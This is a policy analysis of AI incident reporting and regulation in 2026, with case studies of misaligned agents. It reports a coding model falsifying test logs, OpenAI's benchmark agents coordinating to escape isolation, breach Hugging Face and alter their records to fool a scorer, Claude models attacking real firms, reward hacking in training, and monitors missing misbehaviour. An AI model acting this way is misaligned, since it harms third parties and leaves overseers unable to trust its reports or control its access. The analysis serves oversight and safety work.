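Safety regulators have usually required the company responsible to tell an authority after an accident, so that others can avoid similar ones. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA isn't the aviation regulator, so a pilot can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the people who could punish her for it.

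The EU's AI Act follows the accident model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice turns this into deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
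| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 of the Act, which is in the part that the Commission proposed to postpone, separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report incidents. They generally have 15 days to do so, but only 10 days for a death and two days for the widest or most disruptive incidents.

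California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as injuries from a loss of control. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

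These deadlines are for reporting to an official, while the 90-day deadline is for disclosing to the public. An incident report can reach the official within two days and stay confidential for years.

### What would happen to a report of deception

The testing firm with the edited logs would get a different response from each channel.

| Channel | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Developer's reward programme | Probably out of scope, unless an attacker could trigger the behaviour |
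| CERT/CC | Could coordinate if several developers' models did it, but its methods suit weaknesses that attackers exploit |
| Gold Eagle | Outside its purpose |
| FLARE-AI | Accepts it as a hazard and sends copies wherever the firm chooses |
| EU AI Office | Not a serious incident, because nobody was harmed |
| California | Reportable only if it meets all the conditions for deception |

The developer might well act on the report anyway, since customers don't want a coding model that falsifies logs. But if the firm had tested the model under a confidentiality agreement like those Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, it might not be allowed to warn anyone else, even after the developer retrained the model.

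In Europe, the code sets no reporting deadline when an outsider finds that a model misleads people but has caused no harm. The finding would still be relevant to the assessment of the risk of losing control, which the AI Office receives, but the developer writes that assessment itself.

California's rules come closest to covering this case. If the firm had been testing whether the model would lie, the exclusion for tests designed to bring out deception would probably apply. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the firm was only checking the model's programming and found the edited logs by chance. Even then, the developer could argue that a few false reports about a small program don't show a greater risk of catastrophe, or that the model deceived the testing firm and not the developer. The exclusion spares officials a report on every staged experiment, but it also leaves out the tests most likely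 to find deception.

An NSA tester who found the edited logs would have no obvious procedure to follow. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers weaknesses in information systems but excludes mere misuse of a product's features, so a model's habit of misreporting its work might never come before the review board. If it did, members might see a reason to keep the flaw secret if a foreign ministry relied on the model, but they would have to weigh that against the risk to every American hospital and bank using the same model.

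Even a report that met California's conditions would do little to warn other users directly. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish annual summaries from January 2027 that combine incidents and leave out developers' names.

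## Legal force, speed and conflicts of interest

A developer that breaks California's reporting rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the Five Eyes agencies impose no penalty on companies that ignore their May 2026 guidance on AI agents. A company may still follow the guidance because an insurer asks about it or because a judge might later ask why it didn't. But cyber guidance rarely becomes compulsory until someone with other powers adopts it.

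### How advice becomes compulsory

CISA comes closest to giving orders, because a 2014 law on federal information security lets it issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies of the US government. In 2021, it directed them to fix any flaw on its public list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks of the flaw being listed. Agencies that miss the deadline face no fine. Many private companies voluntarily use the list to decide what to patch first. The NSA gained a similar power over national security systems in 2022. Neither agency can use its directives to tell an AI developer how to train or test a model.

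A government department can impose any piece of advice on AI developers by making it a condition of buying from them. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, so a supplier could lose its government business without having broken any law. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

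Britain turned its advice into a standard. With help from the NCSC, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a draft code of practice on AI cyber security in May 2024 and the final version in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from designing systems that can withstand attack to disposing safely of old data and models. The code separates what a company "shall" do from what it "should" do, so an assessor can check whether the company has complied.

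The government then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which issued it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies across Europe have to adopt such a standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Companies don't have to follow it, but a hospital that buys a chatbot can now require the standard in the contract, and a supplier that doesn't meet it is then in breach. The dental practice's booking agent could probably meet the standard and still leave patients off the list, because the standard is about keeping attackers out.

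### Five years or three days

The EU started with a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The largest fines, for banned uses such as social scoring, can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover, and the AI Office could not impose these fines until August 2026. Some of the delay is understandable, because lawmakers wrote most of the rules for these models in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT exposed gaps in the original proposal.

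The technical standards have been slower still. In May 2023 the Commission asked two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that would show makers of high-risk systems how to comply. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. EN 304 223 is not a substitute, because ETSI did not write it in response to the Commission's request.

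| Measure | Began | Result | Time taken | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Powers began August 2026 | Over five years | Binding |
| EU standards for high-risk systems | Request, May 2023 | Missed April 2025 deadline | Over two years | Voluntary, but following them counts as evidence of compliance |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Draft, May 2024 | Standard, December 2025 | 19 months | Voluntary |
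| ASD's notice on the gym booking | News report, 10 August 2026 | Notice, 11 August 2026 | One day | Voluntary |
| US restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Letter, 12 June 2026 | Three days | Binding |

The cyber agencies appear quick partly because people have little reason to contest advice. A company that could lose 3 per cent of its turnover under a rule will argue over the wording, and so will groups that want the rule to be stricter. ASD could publish in a day because it relied on a news report and its advice was not binding.

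That explanation doesn't work for the bottom row, where the US government acted within three days and the company had to comply at once.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners to defend their own systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to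 restrict access to an AI model.

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, not from a cyber agency. Most of the bureau's work on AI has been deciding which chips can go to China.

Officials feared that foreign attackers would get round Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking ability. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said this made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the government already knew about them.

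*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight succeeded. If that's right, foreigners who were denied Fable 5 could have gotten the same capability elsewhere, at least for this one technique. The officials' worry was still reasonable, because they had learned within three days of the launch that the safeguards had a flaw, and they couldn't know whether the next one would be as minor.

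### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions. The first restricts exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and did not mention military intelligence use. The second lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

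Both provisions apply only if something is exported, and that requirement is the weak point. Suppose a German engineer in Boston asks Fable 5 to repair a program. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to her as an export to Germany, even though nothing has left Boston. But she gets only a repaired program and never sees the model's weights or source code, and the bureau has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release.

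Commerce could answer that access amounts to release because a determined user can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay persuasively replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules don't count showing a foreigner the finished program as a release. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law may not cover it.

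Rozenshtein nonetheless found the legal theory plausible, at least on its face, but he wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess which provisions Commerce had used. The later essay calls the theory "novel and uncertain". No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

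### What eighteen days achieved

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

So the restriction got a hole closed in under three weeks, after a voluntary request had apparently failed. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own software. An order against all foreigners would, on its face, also have shut out the British AI Security Institute, which had spent the weeks before the launch attacking Fable's safeguards so that Anthropic could strengthen them.

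The letter received little review before it was sent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said this was CAISI's function. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter went out, but the finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

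Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409. The scheme is formally voluntary, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for 18 days will probably not see it that way.

The EU AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a model, but it must act under a published law, and the company has a right to be heard and can challenge the order in the EU's courts. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, which describes the European arrangement better than the American one. No one has yet tested whether the AI Office could order a withdrawal within three days.

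### Agencies that want to use the models

Intelligence agencies have long had a use for unpatched software flaws. Since June 2026, American agencies have also been under instructions to adopt frontier models quickly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump directs that national security staff get the most advanced models "without delay". He gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to speed up their purchasing so that their staff no longer have worse models than the public. In May, the Department of War had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks.

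This leaves the NSA with many roles. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Under the memorandum, its AI centre helps developers protect their models from theft and distillation, its director submits standard methods for testing AI in national security, and its own analysts are among the customers. If an NSA tester finds that a new model sometimes misreports what it has done, she has a reason to hold it back, but other NSA staff have been told to get it into use.

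Being a customer can also make an agency more careful, since it suffers first if a model misbehaves. Trump's memorandum requires the AI that these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and tells them to prioritise research on all four qualities. It defines each term. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. The memorandum's definition of an AI incident includes malfunctions as well as attacks. As written, these provisions are broader than the NSA's usual idea of AI security.

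One clause, however, requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause follows a February dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found that designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

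Under this clause, the developer could warn the Pentagon that a model deceives its users but could not withdraw the model. The military understandably doesn't want a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment in a war. But the developer is often the first to learn of such deception, because it has the training records and sees how the model behaves for everyone else. People could still switch the model off, but the decision would belong to the Pentagon, which had orders to move quickly.

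The memorandum also cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the accompanying guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC campaigns for privacy, so its hostility is unsurprising, but agencies will put some of the detail in a classified annex that EPIC can't check.

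### Testers who need the companies

The civilian bodies can't do much without the goodwill of the companies that make the models, though they don't want to use the models for spying.

When Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government earlier access, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The offer is valuable because CAISI is small and short of money, but it means that a company being tested would supply some of its testers' computing power and technical help. Britain's institute has a milder conflict of interest, since OpenAI contributes to its alignment research fund.

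The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic included it in an announcement to customers. Nobody outside the two organizations can see what CAISI's researchers tested or what they added after the quoted words "extraordinarily strong". A regulator with its own right of access could publish the whole finding, including any parts the company didn't like.

Like the American centre and Singapore's IMDA, the EU AI Office has a mandate to help the industry, since it promotes AI innovation as well as enforcing the Act. This doesn't prove that any of these bodies has been lenient with a company, but it means that civilian bodies cannot take their own independence for granted when they criticise the intelligence agencies.

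Companies can have conflicts of interest too. Amazon, whose report led to the restriction, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also sells its own models. Such interests are a reason for an official body to reproduce a company's finding before acting on it, even though the finding may be correct. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

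Funding may matter more here than law. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which unlike CISA has the power to stop a model, has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, though most of that would presumably go toward enforcement on chips and other goods.

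### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of checks that it asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
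- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. After the summer's break-ins, a document signed by the president addresses misuse and misalignment in the same sentence, which few of the cyber agencies' own documents do.

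The structure, which comes from neither tradition, resembles the way a large company oversees its accounts. Managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again and a board committee supervises. Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton knows that model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020.

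Financial auditing has a known weakness in that the company pays its own auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The United States has no equivalent body for AI auditors.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Clayton's task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies will set those standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing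 their work.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, though it could unintentionally lead to one. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models and then doesn't hire one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force, which puts him in an awkward position because his agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI while he negotiates voluntary commitments with them.

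### Joined, or one above the other

The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, reports to him and his chief of staff. Its other vice chairs are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

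The arrangement combines the security and safety traditions in what it asks companies to do, but gives security the leading role in running it. The consumer protection authority has a seat, the Accord mentions alignment, and a body concerned only with foreign hackers would have had little reason to ask for board committees. But the chair coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and none of the members named so far runs NIST, whose staff have spent years working out how to measure the things the companies have now promised to control. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that an intelligence chief now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

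The wording of the December commitments supports the same conclusion. The companies are to monitor the alignment of their models in critical areas so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A model that breaks into another company's network clearly fails this requirement. The coding model that edited its own test logs and reported success might meet it, since it edited only files it already had permission to change. The minimum standards due in January could cover such a model if the companies choose to write them that way.

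## Whether security guidance catches misaligned behaviour

A company can block an AI agent from its payroll system without knowing whether the most likely danger is a hacker, a bug or the agent's own methods. One view is that security guidance therefore already deals with misalignment, and does so better than guidance that relies on predicting a model's goals. The other is that it limits the damage at one company without addressing the cause. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both views.

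### The case that it catches more

Limits on access work whatever the motive. An agent without a login for the customer database can't copy it, whether for a criminal or to improve its own score. To set the limit, an administrator needs to know only what the agent's job requires. They don't have to predict what the agent will try to do, which developers can't yet do reliably. Anthropic itself says that training extremely powerful models to be robustly aligned is an unsolved technical challenge.

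Security staff have also long planned for trusted insiders who abuse their access, such as a clerk with a valid login who starts selling records. Because they can't screen out every such person, they split sensitive jobs between two people, keep logs that the clerk can't edit, and cancel her login as soon as something looks wrong. In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the cyber agencies apply the same idea to a hijacked agent, which could use its legitimate access to take data or disable defences while appearing to work normally. They had an attacker in mind, but the description fits a misaligned agent equally well.

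A hijacked AI agent and a misaligned one are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose an insurance company's agent starts copying claims files to an unfamiliar server. An attacker may have hijacked it, or it may have found that it can process claims faster there. In either case, the engineer on duty should cut the connection first and work out the reason afterwards.

Security analysts don't rely on a suspect system's own account of what it has done. A tester who expects accidents may assume that an agent's reports are honest but sometimes mistaken, and that assumption is wrong for an agent that scores better when it misreports.

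In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar treated the summer's break-ins as a security problem. He described the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that cybersecurity fundamentals from three decades ago still decide the outcome. He works for Sophos, which sells security products, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

### The case that it neglects the problem

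Limits on access don't change a model's tendencies, which come from training, and the developer supplies the same model to thousands of customers. If a bank confines its agent carefully and a small charity doesn't, the charity suffers the harm. The May guidance gives developers only a few lines on training. It recommends rewarding agents for respecting security constraints, using training examples built to provoke bad behaviour, and letting agents practise in simulated environments where mistakes do no real damage.

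The American testing scheme also selects models by their hacking ability, so officials could overlook a model that is mediocre at hacking but slants the research it helps with, or tells its developer that a successor passed tests that the successor had failed.

Some harm involves no breach. The payments company's misaligned agent lost money through payments it had permission to make. A customer service agent rewarded for ending conversations quickly could also falsely promise a refund without needing extra access.

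Another objection is secrecy. Researchers need records of a model's reasoning and training, and preferably the model itself, to learn why it misbehaves. If an intelligence agency finds the misbehaviour in a classified test, the people best able to correct the training might never hear of it.

Containment may also weaken over time. It works as long as the people who build the barriers find the gaps before the agent does, and AI models now find software flaws in large numbers. A developer that relied on barriers alone would have no defence left once a model got through them.

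### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

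Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

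Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check. The agents set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and this seems to have been their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

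In July, the Australian Signals Directorate had understood that the models were trying to get the solutions, which was part of the explanation. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 89 showed interest in solutions or in other agents' records, while 97 showed interest in the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents kept coordinating after finding the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

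The difference matters for designing defences because an agent that wants a better grade has reason to interfere with the grader and the evidence, while a thief who wants an answer key can leave once he has it. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small alterations. The investigators saw the agents trying to deceive the automated scorer, but saw very little sign that they were hiding from people.

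The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a real person asking for data access. Most carried on, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

This weakens the comparison with human insiders. Splitting a job between two clerks works because the second clerk may object or report the first. The May guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but in July hundreds of copies of the same model approved of each other's plans and recruited more copies. A separate reviewer might do better. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model it uses to review risky actions in its customer products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run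 it tested.

METR's investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what is marked in the text. The investigators could not question the research model. Because the records were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agreed scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

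### Two weeks of warning

OpenAI's security staff had seen signs of trouble before the attack. OpenAI traces the agents' message board to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared internal software service. The agent that wrote the first note needed a missing file about proteins and wasn't trying to hack anything. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as agents reaching the internet without permission.

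On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity overwhelmed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route.

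This would have been a competent response to a human intruder who had found one way in. But the agents still had impossible tasks and the same training, so they had the same reason to look for another way. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. A security team that prepares only for "agent compromise", the term in the May guidance, could easily make the same mistake.

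Even so, a security tool gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. If the responders had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the agents' behaviour, they would probably have prevented the attack. Hugging Face's defenders cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

| Measure | Who recommends it | In place at OpenAI in early July | Would it have been enough? |
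|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate agents from the internet and each other | Cyber agencies, May 2026 | Partly, but they shared a service with a route outside | Yes, if the isolation had held |
| Remove access that agents don't need | Cyber agencies, May 2026 | Tightened after 5 July | No, agents found another flaw |
| Monitor agents' reasoning as well as their actions | Cyber agencies, May 2026 | Not across research tests | Probably, if staff had acted on the alert |
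| Stop a test until its containment is sound | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Staff let the test run in June and resumed testing too early in July | Probably, for this attack |
| Assess what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do | EU code, 2025 | OpenAI found the main warning signs in training only afterwards | Unclear |

OpenAI reports that the monitoring it introduced in response to the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight. But the cyber agencies had recommended monitoring agents' "internal reasoning" ten weeks before the attack, and AI developers regard the same measure as part of alignment work.

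The number of agents made isolation harder. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can share the method with the rest. A barrier that holds in a test of ten agents may therefore fail against a thousand, so developers need several barriers that don't share a weakness.

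The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In later experiments, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to what a business should expect from the agent it buys.

For the same reason, advice to businesses could have done little to prevent it. A hospital that followed every recommendation for operators would not have affected a test inside OpenAI. The May guidance does address developers, but mainly as makers of products for others to use. OpenAI also never meant to release the research model, so measures that begin shortly before a release, such as the report to the EU AI Office or the NSA's early access, might not have covered it in time.

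### What the research model had learned

OpenAI's review of the model's training supports the criticism that security guidance neglects the cause of misaligned behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common in one of those runs.

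Some broken tasks are hard to avoid in training on this scale, and OpenAI points out that an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a customer wants. But rewarding an agent in training for getting round an obstacle teaches it to do so, and restricting its access later will not remove what it learned.

Anthropic tested the connection with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be between about 26% and 52%. The simulation required little hacking skill, so the difference probably reflects the altered model's tendency to attack rather than its ability.

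OpenAI's plans draw on both the security and safety traditions. It is strengthening its isolation and monitoring. It is also changing its rewards, training models to be more honest about their actions, and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run when misaligned behaviour appears. The May guidance would have suggested much of the work on isolation and monitoring, but little of the rest.

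The May episode with the protein file also counts against selecting models by cyber ability. The agents developed the habit of improvising ways to communicate while doing ordinary work, and an official who looked only at hacking tests would have missed how it started. But the agents could not have done nearly as much harm in July without strong hacking skills, so cyber ability is still a sensible guide to how urgently a model needs containment.

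### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, while assembling records for METR. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. The instructions described a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

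| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
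| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated third party's system | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it instead concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have obliged them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly.

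The researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

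The configuration error let the models reach real companies. An ordinary security review could have found the error, closed the connection and ended there. Only the later experiments showed that Mythos 5 would probably have behaved much the same even with more warning.

Isolation was the most important missing measure. Both the May guidance and the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for it, and Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened with it in place. That is the best evidence for the security side in either company's account. However, isolation isn't always possible. In the separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

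The instructions also never specified which systems the model could attack. The May guidance recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, and the October practices tell developers to state what is off limits. Such a rule would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but the experiments give less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and couldn't. The May guidance advises that agents should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, but this is useful only if someone has given them a way to do so. Providing one may be the simplest remedy for any of the incidents, and a safety engineer would recognise it as an emergency stop that the machine can operate itself.

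Monitoring was too weak to catch any of this promptly. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. It has since tried several monitors on the records of the three incidents it studied in depth, and new monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that protect Fable 5 from misuse by customers would have blocked all three incidents, but testers have to turn such filters off because they block any hacking exercise.

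A monitor designed to catch sabotage after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations. It flagged about half when it could see only the actions and their results. This should worry anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, and a security analyst's reluctance to take a suspect's word would have helped. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, so developers probably need one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't.

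### The training that Anthropic left out

While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic prepared training exercises with impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with these exercises and one without. Staff worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and found the version without them much more usable. That version became Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

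Later experiments support this conclusion. A partly trained version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 5.2 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and a version trained from the same starting point with more alignment exercises scored 2.8. An AI grader assigned the scores in simulated situations, so they may not predict behaviour on a real network. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

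Nothing in the May guidance would have led Anthropic to keep those exercises. The closest recommendation is to train agents in simulated environments, which the agencies meant as a safe way for agents to learn from mistakes, but this could also teach agents that mistakes have no consequences. Anthropic suspects that its models may be inclined to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

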